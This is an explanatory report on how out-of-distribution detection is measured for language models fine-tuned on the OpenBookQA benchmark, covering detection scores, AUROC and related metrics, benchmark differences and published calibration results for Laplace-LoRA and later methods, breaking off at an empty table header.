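# Out-of-distribution detection for language models fine-tuned on question answering: how it is measured and what the scores show

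## How a fine-tuned model is tested on questions from another benchmark

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. The methods come largely from work on image classifiers, where a typical test shows a network pictures that fit none of its classes. For language models, researchers often use multiple-choice questions. They take a trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on one benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Then they test it on questions held out from the same benchmark, the in-distribution (ID) set, and on questions from another benchmark, the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. They compute a detection score for each question from the model's output. The score is useful if it indicates higher confidence on the ID set than on the OOD set.

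A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice school science questions always answers with a letter, even when a user asks about contract law, and nothing about the letter shows that the question is unfamiliar. A score that was reliably lower on questions unlike the training data would let software withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. The model's own probabilities, without adjustment, are a doubtful guide. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a school science benchmark and found an average gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, even on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

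In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on the OpenBookQA (OBQA) benchmark and tested whether the models' scores separated OBQA questions from those of three other benchmarks. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) repeated the test on Llama3-8B, using both the code Li and colleagues released and an independent implementation. Together, the two papers document nearly every step of the test.

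### Fine-tuning and reading off an answer

OBQA questions have four answer options. For example, one question is whether a pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat would let the most heat through. McNamara's prompt contains an instruction to return the label of the correct answer, then the question, the lettered choices and the word "Answer:". The model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next, but only the logits for the letters A to D are used. In ordinary fine-tuning, a softmax turns these four logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and training raises the probability of the correct letter. This produces a single set of weights with no extra treatment of uncertainty, which papers in this field call the MAP (maximum a posteriori) baseline.

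Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so these studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer of the frozen model multiplies its input *a* by a weight matrix W₀, LoRA adds a second product, so the output becomes W₀*a* + BA*a*. Training changes only A and B. Yang and colleagues use rank 8, which means that A has eight rows and B has eight columns. For a square weight matrix 4,096 wide, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Llama2-7B has roughly 6 million trainable numbers in total, in matrices added to the query and value matrices of the attention layers and to the output layer.

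McNamara trained for 10,080 steps on batches of four questions, or about eight passes through OBQA's 4,957 training questions. Training used no questions from the OOD benchmarks.

Questions in a batch differ in length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The position of the padding affects every score computed afterwards. If it comes at the end, code that always reads the last position picks up the logits that follow the padding instead of those that follow the prompt. McNamara's independent implementation therefore puts the padding on the left.

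### Detection scores

**Maximum probability** is the highest probability the model assigns to any answer option. With four options, it ranges from 0.25, when the model assigns each option the same probability, to 1.

**Entropy** depends on the probabilities of all the options. For probabilities p₁ to p_K, where K is the number of options, it is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, measured in bits. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options share it equally. Two questions can have the same maximum probability but different entropies. With four options, for example, the entropy is 1 bit if two of them have a probability of 0.5 each, and 1.79 bits if one has 0.5 and the other three have one sixth each.

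**Uncertainty mass** needs a model that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of answer probabilities. Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains a model to do this in one forward pass. The SoftPlus function, ln(1 + eˣ), turns each option's logit into a positive number, the evidence e_k for that option. Adding 1 gives the Dirichlet parameter α_k. If K is the number of options and S is the sum of the parameters, the expected probability of option k is α_k/S and the uncertainty mass is K/S. Many papers call this quantity vacuity. It comes from subjective logic, a calculus of belief in which each option receives a belief mass of e_k/S and the remaining K/S is not assigned to any option.

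Take one four-option question on which the model produces evidence of 6 for option A and none for the rest, or (6, 0, 0, 0). (SoftPlus never quite reaches zero, so the zeros stand for very small numbers.) The parameters are (7, 1, 1, 1) and S is 10. Dividing by S gives expected probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The scores follow:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 7/10 | 0.7 |
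| Entropy | −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 | 1.357 bits, out of a possible 2 |
| Uncertainty mass | 4/10 | 0.4 |

If the evidence is instead (13, 1, 1, 1), the parameters double to (14, 2, 2, 2), but the probabilities do not change, and neither do maximum probability and entropy. The uncertainty mass halves to 0.2 because it depends on the total amount of evidence, which the probabilities alone do not show. A softmax has no equivalent of this score, since adding the same amount to all four logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so Li and colleagues score their non-EDL models only by maximum probability. When all the evidence falls on one of four options, maximum probability equals 1 minus three quarters of the uncertainty mass, so the two scores rank such questions in the same order of confidence.

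A large uncertainty mass may not mean that a question is foreign to the model. EDL trains only on ID questions, with an objective that combines a squared error on the answer with a penalty on evidence for wrong options. The objective has no term for other kinds of questions, so low evidence on them would be a by-product of training and is not guaranteed. The penalty also does not limit evidence for the correct option, which can make the model overconfident. Li and colleagues propose a variant, IB-EDL, that adds a term to keep the evidence down. McNamara cites two deeper doubts. Gao and colleagues describe the K/S formula as "somewhat arbitrary", and Shen and colleagues argue that EDL may not capture a model's own uncertainty, in the Bayesian sense, at all.

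**Mutual information** between the prediction and the weights measures how much the answer depends on which of several plausible sets of weights the model has. One forward pass through one set of weights is not enough to compute it, so researchers obtain other sets by fine-tuning several models separately (a deep ensemble), by switching off random units at test time (Monte Carlo dropout), or by using Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues. After ordinary fine-tuning, Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian distribution around the LoRA weights, calculates the resulting distribution of logits for each question, and averages the probabilities over samples from that distribution.

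Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose one set of weights gives the probabilities above, with 0.7 on A, and a second set puts the 0.7 on B. Each prediction has an entropy of 1.357 bits. Their average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which has an entropy of 1.722 bits, so the mutual information is 0.365 bits. If both sets of weights had given the same probabilities, it would have been zero, however uncertain each prediction was.

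### Comparing the two sets with the AUROC

The AUROC is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two sets of questions. Li and colleagues label ID questions 1 and OOD questions 0, so a higher score has to mean more confidence. Maximum probability already rises with confidence. Uncertainty mass and entropy fall, so Li and colleagues take the reciprocal of uncertainty mass, and entropy needs a minus sign.

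The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID question gets a more confident score than a randomly chosen OOD question, with ties counting half. For small sets it takes only a pencil. Let three ID questions have maximum probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and three OOD questions 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. That makes nine pairs:

| ID score | against OOD 0.85 | against OOD 0.55 | against OOD 0.40 |
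|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 6.5, and 6.5 divided by 9 is 0.722.

The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from another way to calculate the same number. The detector accepts a question as ID if its score is at or above a threshold. As the threshold moves down from above the highest score, the curve plots the share of ID questions accepted against the share of OOD questions accepted. For these six scores, the area under the curve is again 0.722. Because the curve covers every threshold, the tester doesn't have to choose one.

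An AUROC of 1 means that every ID question scores higher than every OOD question. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD questions tend to get the more confident scores. Real test sets are scored the same way, but with more pairs. For example, comparing 500 OBQA questions with 1,172 from the harder part of ARC, a collection of school science exam questions, gives 586,000 pairs.

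Some papers also report the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Its baseline depends on the share of ID questions in the mixture. An uninformative score gets an AUPR of about 0.30 when 30% of the questions are ID and about 0.52 when 52% are, and both proportions occur in McNamara's tests.

### The benchmarks

The same few collections recur in these experiments, with OBQA as the ID set and the others as OOD sets.

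| Benchmark | Origin | Subject | Options | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | crowd workers, writing from a list of science facts | elementary science plus common knowledge | 4 | 500 |
| ARC-Challenge | school exams; questions that two simple programs got wrong | grade-school science | 4, with rare exceptions | 1,172 |
| ARC-Easy | school exams; the remaining questions | grade-school science | 4, with rare exceptions | 2,376 |
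| CommonsenseQA (CSQA) | crowd workers, writing from a graph of everyday concepts | everyday knowledge | 5 | about 1,220 (validation split) |
| MMLU mathematics | exam and practice questions from public sources | high-school and college mathematics, abstract algebra | 4 | about 470 |

Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, built OBQA from 1,326 elementary science facts. A crowd worker received one fact, such as that metal conducts heat, combined it with a piece of common knowledge, and wrote a question with one correct and three incorrect answers. The worker then had to revise the question until two programs, one based on text retrieval and one on word association, both failed to answer it. The question was kept if at least four of five other workers then answered it correctly. Of 8,140 questions, 2,183 were discarded. An in-house expert made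 a further selection for the development and test sets.

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, built ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, from 7,787 science questions that people had written for school pupils. The Challenge set contains the questions that both a retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program answered incorrectly, and the Easy set contains the rest. The test sizes in the table come from AI2 (2018), the institute behind both OBQA and ARC, and match those listed by the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. McNamara counted four options in 7,750 of the ARC questions, three in 22 and five in 15.

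The number of questions from CSQA and from the MMLU subsets can be calculated from the share of ID questions in McNamara's mixtures. The 500 OBQA questions are the ID questions, and they make up 0.291 of the mixture with CSQA and 0.516 of the mixture with MMLU mathematics. The mixtures therefore contain about 1,220 CSQA questions and 470 MMLU mathematics questions.

Studies that use the same benchmark do not always score the same questions. Some ARC questions label their options 1 to 4 instead of with letters. McNamara's independent implementation accepts only lettered options, so it drops 22 questions from the Challenge test set and 98 from the Easy one, while Li and colleagues' code keeps them. Yang and colleagues test on the validation splits, which contain only 299 Challenge and 570 Easy questions by AI2's counts. Each difference is minor, but AUROCs from different papers may describe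 different samples.

### What "out of distribution" can mean for a pretrained model

For an image classifier trained from scratch, the training set gives the word "distribution" a fairly clear meaning. A fine-tuned language model is trained first on an enormous body of text and then on a few thousand questions. OBQA and ARC have been public since 2018, CSQA since 2019 and MMLU since 2020, all before Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the pretraining text may have included any of these benchmarks, possibly with the answers. "Out of distribution" can therefore safely mean only that a question lies outside the benchmark used for fine-tuning. The question may still have appeared in the pretraining text, and the model may have the knowledge to answer it.

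Accuracy gives some idea of how different each question set is from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on OBQA and tested it on several sets. It correctly answered 78.7% of OBQA questions, 77.7% of ARC-Easy, 67.9% of ARC-Challenge, 42.0% of MMLU's computer science questions and 37.4% of its law questions. Because the model did almost as well on ARC-Easy as on OBQA, it would be hard to call a detector a failure for giving both sets the same scores, except by the convention that questions from another benchmark count as out-of-distribution. McNamara raises the same issue and suggests that a second commonsense benchmark may still fall within what the model was fine-tuned to do.

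Researchers grade how far an OOD set is from the fine-tuning benchmark. In a near shift, the OOD set is close to the benchmark in subject and format, and in a far shift it is distant. McNamara, who borrows the terms from image research, suggests that ARC may be near and MMLU mathematics far. Yang and colleagues classify ARC as a smaller distribution shift and MMLU's computer science, engineering, law and health questions as a larger one. Their experiment measured accuracy and calibration under shift. Calibration is how well the model's stated probabilities match its accuracy on the OOD set. It differs from detection because a model can be well calibrated on two benchmarks and still give them overlapping scores. Both papers base their grading on judgement about what the questions cover, and neither gives a numerical distance.

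"Near" and "far" also run together at least three differences that deserve separate names.

Going from OBQA to MMLU mathematics changes the subject and keeps the four lettered options. It also raises the difficulty, since abstract algebra is much harder than elementary science, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject.

ARC comes closer to isolating difficulty. Its two parts, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, share their sources and format, so a detector that scores them differently is responding mainly to whatever makes the Challenge questions hard. The split is based on how two simple programs from 2018 performed, but the Challenge questions are still harder for later models, as the ten-point accuracy gap above shows. OBQA went through a similar filter, so in that respect it resembles ARC-Challenge more than ARC-Easy.

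CSQA questions have five options, whereas the model was fine-tuned on questions with four. McNamara treats this difference in task format as a possible category of its own, task OOD. The number of options directly affects the scores. Adding a fifth option without evidence to the worked question above lowers its maximum probability from 0.7 to 0.64 and raises its uncertainty mass from 0.4 to 0.45, even though the subject and difficulty stay the same. Scores from two sets can be safely compared only if both sets have the same number of options, K.

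OBQA and ARC questions also differ in surface features. Mihaylov and colleagues used a system that barred negation words such as "not" and "except" from OBQA questions and required a question's answer options to be either all three words or fewer or all four words or more. The average OBQA question is 11.5 tokens long. ARC's exam questions did not have to follow these rules. In EvalScope's standard prompt, ARC's Challenge questions average 454 characters and its Easy questions 410, so a comparison meant to vary difficulty also varies length.

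A fine-tuned model can learn such regularities. Mihaylov and colleagues tested simple neural networks on OBQA, including one that was given only the answer options, and accuracy reached 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model fine-tuned on OBQA may therefore learn partly from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the questions. Its confidence may then drop on ARC because those habits are missing there, even when the science is just as familiar, and this would still raise the AUROC.

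## What the AUROC can and cannot register

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs that a detector orders correctly, so algebra can show which of the detector's properties affect it. Calculations below without a named source were derived for this report.

### Rank order and temperature

The six maximum probabilities used earlier were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55 for ID questions and 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40 for OOD questions. Replacing each value *x* with 0.99 + 0.01*x* puts all six between 0.994 and 0.9995 but keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.722. The same holds for any increasing transformation that applies to ID and OOD questions alike, a condition that mismatched option counts break. A tester therefore gets the same AUROC by taking the reciprocal of uncertainty mass as by putting a minus sign in front of it. For the same reason, a model with at least 99% confidence in every answer, right or wrong,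 can have the same AUROC as a well-calibrated one.

Temperature scaling looks like a transformation of this kind, but with more than two options it is not. It is a common remedy for overconfidence: divide every logit by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and leaves the preferred answer to each question the same. The order of confidence between questions can still change:

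| Logits | Maximum probability at T = 1 | Maximum probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, −10, −10) | 0.525 | 0.386 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.711 | 0.289 |

If the first question is ID and the second is OOD, the pair counts as 0 at T = 1 and as 1 at T = 10. The change occurs at about T = 1.73.

The order can change because the maximum probability is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−d_j/T)), where d_j is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of another option j. At a low temperature, this probability depends mainly on the smallest gap, which is 0.1 for the first question and 2 for the second, so the second question scores higher. At a high temperature, it depends mainly on the sum of the gaps, which is 24.1 for the first question and 6 for the second, so the first scores higher. With two options there is only one gap, so the order cannot change.

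It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives the same formula with a three-class example, but predicts that only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs will be affected. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) constructs three images that are ordered differently at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a measurement in predictive-coding networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Dividing the logits by about 15 lowered the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten seeds. That is an extreme temperature and a different task from OOD detection, so a mild correction to a language model may do much less. Still, the effect is large enough that papers should state the temperature they used.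 For this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports results for raw and rescaled probabilities separately.

### What a perfect error detector would score

A score that equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong would be ideal for withholding wrong answers. Its AUROC as an OOD detector depends only on the model's accuracy on the ID set, *a*, and its accuracy on the OOD set, *b*.

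A random ID question gets a higher score than a random OOD question when the ID answer is right and the OOD answer is wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*). The two scores tie when both answers are right or both are wrong, with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and ties count half. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

AUROC = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

McNamara's Llama3-8B models answered about 88% of OBQA questions correctly. With *a* = 0.88, the formula gives:

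| Accuracy on the OOD set | AUROC of a perfect error detector |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.79 | 0.545 |
| 0.92 | 0.48 |

A perfect error detector scores below chance when the OOD benchmark is easier than the fine-tuning benchmark, and close to chance when the two are similarly difficult. Given the accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama2-7B fine-tuned on OBQA, a perfect error detector would have an AUROC of 0.51 against ARC-Easy, 0.55 against ARC-Challenge and 0.71 against MMLU's law questions.

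Real scores separate right from wrong answers imperfectly. Let *e* be the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, and suppose that nothing else that differs between the benchmarks affects the score. The AUROC is then ½ + (*a* − *b*)(*e* − ½), where *a* is the in-distribution accuracy and *b* is the OOD accuracy. With *a* = 0.88, *b* = 0.40 and *e* = 0.8, the AUROC is 0.644, compared with 0.74 if the score separated right from wrong answers perfectly.

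These formulas can also help explain a published result. McNamara fine-tuned a second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which reached 93.8% accuracy on OBQA. Its AUROCs against ARC-Easy were between 0.376 and 0.406, depending on the score and the training method, so the scores tended to rate OBQA questions as more out-of-distribution than ARC-Easy questions. A score that reflected only correctness could not have gone below 0.469, even if the model had answered every ARC-Easy question correctly. The model must therefore have been more confident on ARC-Easy than on OBQA even after accounting for correctness, perhaps because the ARC-Easy questions were simpler.

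This is less of a problem in image research. When the OOD images belong to classes that the network has no label for, every answer to them is wrong, so *b* is 0, and a perfect error detector for a network with 88% ID accuracy gets an AUROC of 0.94. But a language model can correctly answer questions from an unfamiliar benchmark, so *b* can be above 0.

The two aims differ even for images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish an "outlier label", which records where an input came from, from a "failure label", which records whether the classifier got it wrong. Standard OOD tests use the first, so a score gets a higher AUROC if it is high on ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving out the ID errors. This sets *a* to 1 in the formula, and the three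 values in the table become 0.80, 0.605 and 0.54. The perfect error detector no longer falls below chance, but its AUROC is still low on an easy OOD set.

### Any difference between the sets can raise it

Yes-or-no properties other than correctness can also separate ID from OOD questions. If 80% of ID questions and 30% of OOD questions were shorter than some limit, a score that recorded only whether a question was under that limit would have an AUROC of ½ + (0.80 − 0.30)/2 = 0.75, without using a language model.

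*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that no score can have a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which is how probable an input is under the OOD distribution relative to the ID distribution. (If ID questions are the positives, the ratio is inverted.) This limit follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart. The ratio does not depend on the model or its errors. For OBQA against ARC, an ideal detector would use OBQA's shorter questions and lack of negation words, because they help identify the source.

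Paplhám and colleagues also ranked fourteen uncertainty methods for image classifiers, not language models, by OOD detection and by how well they identified regret, the part of a model's error that the best possible predictor would avoid. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels per picture, the rank correlation was 0.18 for near OOD sets and 0.04 for far ones. On a dataset of apparent ages in photographs of faces, it was 0.64 and 0.47. A high AUROC for OOD detection is therefore sometimes a guide to how well a method identifies regret, but not a reliable one.

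*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, includes a control that shows how much an irrelevant difference can raise the AUROC. In the main tests, a disturbance begins partway through a run, and the detector should flag the steps after that point. The control applies the same labels to runs of a simulated moon landing with no disturbance. One detector still averaged an AUROC of 0.812, because the later steps of a landing differ from the earlier ones even without a disturbance. The benchmark therefore relies mainly on comparisons between steps at matched times. A rough equivalent for question answering would be to compare questions of similar length.

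A low AUROC is also ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores such as maximum probability measure uncertainty about which label is right, not uncertainty about where the input came from. An ambiguous ID question gets a low score although it is familiar, and an unfamiliar question can get a high score because some feature strongly suggests one answer. The paper treats this as a flaw in the whole approach that better scoring rules cannot fix. For fine-tuned language models, this criticism fits near shifts much better than OOD sets that are both unfamiliar and difficult, where it may be too strong because the two kinds of uncertainty tend to rise together.

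### Pooling several OOD sets

A tester who has several OOD sets may want a single number. With *m* ID questions, an OOD set of n_j questions contributes *m* × n_j pairs. The pooled AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all of them, so *m* cancels and

pooled AUROC = Σ n_j A_j / Σ n_j,

where A_j is the AUROC against set j alone. It is an average weighted by the size of each OOD set.

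Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.50 against a near set of 500 questions and 0.95 against a far set of 2,000. The pooled AUROC is 0.86, which hides that the detector does no better than chance on the near set. A large set with a low AUROC can also hide most of a good result on a smaller set. ARC-Easy has about five times as many test questions as the MMLU mathematics set, so if the AUROCs were 0.55 on ARC-Easy and 0.92 on mathematics, the pooled value would be 0.61.

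A plain average of the separate AUROCs doesn't depend on the size of each set, but it still depends on which sets are included. In the first example the average is 0.725, and adding two more far sets, each with an AUROC of 0.95, raises it to 0.84 even though the detector hasn't changed. The image benchmark OpenOOD helps by keeping near and far sets in separate groups, but readers still need the AUROC for each set to see where a detector fails.

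### AUPR and the mixture of questions

Precision is the share of accepted questions that are ID, and recall is the share of ID questions that the detector accepts. The AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall. Adding more OOD questions of the same kind does not change the AUROC, but it lowers precision because the detector accepts more of them.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) uses simulated scores to isolate the effect of class imbalance. It compares 100 positives with 100 negatives, then repeats every negative 99 times. The AUROC is 0.866 in both cases, but average precision, the usual way to calculate the AUPR, falls from 0.884 to 0.354.

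With the 500 OBQA questions as positives, a random score has an AUPR of about the share of positives, which is 0.174 against ARC-Easy and 0.516 against MMLU mathematics. (The expected AUPR is 0.002 to 0.003 higher in samples of this size.) An AUPR of 0.50 would therefore be a strong result against ARC-Easy but worse than chance against MMLU mathematics. In McNamara's tests, one IB-EDL model scored by uncertainty mass had an AUROC of 0.596 against ARC-Easy and 0.597 against a version of CSQA cut to four options, but its AUPRs were 0.238 and 0.402. Most of that gap comes from the share of positives, which was 0.174 for ARC-Easy and 0.337 for CSQA.

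Pooling OOD sets makes the AUPR still harder to interpret, because the pooled AUPR is not an average of the separate values. If ARC-Easy and MMLU mathematics form one OOD set, a random score has an AUPR of 0.15, which is lower than its AUPR against either set alone.

Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the score changes the AUPR but not the AUROC, so many papers report both AUPR-In, with ID inputs as positives, and AUPR-Out, with OOD inputs as positives. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, combines the two in a harmonic mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports average precision separately for each share of OOD inputs, which shows how the metric varies with that share.

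### Performance at one threshold

Software that uses a detector has to accept or flag each question, which requires a threshold. The most common measure at a single threshold is the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), where lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

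Other papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so the same name can mean the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both versions in the literature and some papers that did not specify which one they used. The two versions can give very different values. In the table below, ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions, and the distance between their means is set so that every row has the same AUROC.

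| Spread of the scores | AUROC | OOD accepted when 95% of ID is accepted | ID flagged when 95% of OOD is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.856 | 56% | 56% |
| OOD twice as wide | 0.856 | 36% | 82% |
| ID twice as wide | 0.856 | 82% | 36% |

In the first row, the detector accepts more than half of the OOD questions as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold, even though an AUROC of 0.856 sounds fairly good. FPR95 also has a weakness, since it depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of the ID set, which for OBQA is only 25 questions.

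The measures can also rank methods differently. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results for text classifiers trained on newsgroup posts. When the OOD texts come from RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing inference, a method by Zhou and colleagues has a higher AUROC than a cross-entropy baseline (0.956 to 0.945), but the baseline has a better AUPR (0.902 to 0.860) and FPR95 (0.285 to 0.312). When they come from the film-review set SST-2, the baseline has a slightly higher AUROC (0.981 to 0.978), but it accepts 8.7% of OOD texts at the 95% threshold, compared with 1.5% for the other method.

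A tester who sets a new threshold for each OOD set uses information that a deployed system would not have. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend choosing one threshold, from ID data or a separate validation set, and keeping it for all OOD sets. They tried this with two image detectors trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ID images, one of them, ODIN, missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD set and 50.9% of those in a set of photographed house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.899.

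They also propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), to capture how far apart the two groups of scores lie. For OOD scores between 0 and 1, it averages the two error rates over all thresholds. The area under each error curve is simply a mean score, or 1 minus one, so the measure reduces to

AUTC = ½ + (mean ID score − mean OOD score)/2,

where lower is better. Using 1 minus maximum probability as the score, the six questions at the start of this section have an AUTC of 0.417. After the transformation that squeezed them into a narrow band, it is 0.499, close to the value for no separation. The AUTC thus registers what the AUROC misses, but at a price: rescaling the scores can improve it even if no pair changes order. With four options, 1 minus maximum probability cannot exceed 0.75, so its AUTC cannot fall below 0.125, and comparing it with a score that covers the full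 range would be unfair.

No measure calculated from the two test sets alone can show the share of OOD questions in real use or the costs of the two errors. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the AUROC does not show how far to trust an alert when that share changes, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) treats the ratio of the costs as central to any evaluation. For example, suppose the equal-spread detector from the table is set to accept 95% of ID questions and receives 10,000 questions, 2% of them OOD. It flags 88 of the 200 OOD questions and 490 ID questions, so only 15% of its alerts are correct. If half of the questions were OOD, 90% of its alerts would be correct.

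Whether the detector is worth using at that threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the 2% case, suppose that answering an OOD question does ten times as much harm as needlessly flagging an ID question. If a needless flag counts as one unit of harm, the errors add up to 1,610 units with the detector, compared with 2,000 if the system answered everything. If the two errors are equally harmful, the totals are 602 units with the detector and 200 without it.

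## Comparison tables from one fine-tuning benchmark

Most of the published evidence on how fine-tuned models behave outside their benchmark comes from one experimental design. Researchers fine-tune a model on OBQA with several competing methods, test each version on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and a more distant set such as part of MMLU, and report averages over about three runs. Most of these papers measure calibration under distribution shift, and Li and colleagues also measure out-of-distribution detection. McNamara later found that a mismatch in option counts had inflated their highest AUROCs, which were for the evidential models.

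### The Laplace-LoRA split

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on Llama2-7B in 2023, and later tests followed the same approach. The method starts from a finished MAP model and measures how quickly the training objective worsens as the LoRA weights move away from their fitted values. The Gaussian distribution around those values is narrow in directions where the objective worsens quickly, because the data constrain the weights there, and wide where the objective hardly changes. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. That matrix would have 36 trillion entries for 6 million LoRA weights, so Yang and colleagues use a compressed approximation for each layer.

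The width also depends on a setting called the prior precision, which limits how far the weights can spread in directions that the data constrain poorly. Laplace-LoRA can choose this setting from the training data alone, by maximising an estimate of how probable the training answers are when averaged over all plausible weights. If a question's logits depend strongly on the poorly constrained directions, they vary a lot between samples of the weights, and averaging the resulting probabilities makes the answer less confident.

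The results use two measures, expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy within bins of answers grouped by confidence, averaged across bins and weighted by bin size. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that assigned a probability of 0.25 to each of four options would have a negative log-likelihood of ln 4, or 1.39, on any set of questions.

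| Test set | Accuracy, MAP | Calibration error, MAP | Calibration error, Laplace-LoRA | Neg. log-likelihood, MAP | Neg. log-likelihood, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 78.7% | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 15.8 | 6.2 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 22.2 | 8.8 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| MMLU computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| MMLU engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 | 25.5 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
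| MMLU law | 37.4% | 35.2 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| MMLU health | 48.3% | 34.2 | 17.9 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Calibration errors are in percentage points. Laplace-LoRA lowered both measures on every set, and its accuracy stayed within about three points of the MAP baseline. But on the four MMLU subjects, the MAP model's likelihoods were worse than those from giving each of the four answers equal probability, and Laplace-LoRA's were worse on three. Both models picked the right answer more often than chance, but their likelihoods were poor because they gave the correct answer very little probability when they were wrong.

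The published table's OBQA entries for a deep ensemble (68.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 24.7) appear to have been copied by mistake from the ensemble's results on a small version of Winogrande. The numbers match those results, and the paper elsewhere gives 79.3% and 13.3 for OBQA. The table also gives a standard deviation of zero for every Laplace-LoRA result on an OOD set, although the accuracy of the underlying MAP models varies by up to 3.2 points between runs, so those entries may come from a single run.

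### Later methods on the same split

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split, with two MMLU subjects, chemistry and physics, as the far sets. Its main comparison uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with eight seeds, and a second uses Llama2-7B with three.

Their strongest competitor is BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation), which Wang and colleagues published in 2024. BLoB learns uncertainty during fine-tuning, whereas Laplace-LoRA adds it afterwards. It learns a distribution, defined by a mean and a spread, for every entry of the LoRA matrix A, and draws values from these distributions at each training step. The loss combines the error on the answers with a penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution. At test time, the model answers each question with ten random draws of the weights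 and averages the probabilities. The spreads add about 1.6 million trainable numbers to LoRA's 3.8 million.

ScalaBL, which Samplawski and colleagues propose, makes far fewer numbers random. It puts one scaling factor for each unit of rank between LoRA's matrices B and A, and only these factors are random. At rank 8, each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight spreads, and the whole model needs 912 more trainable parameters than ordinary LoRA.

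| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on OBQA | OBQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU chemistry | MMLU physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
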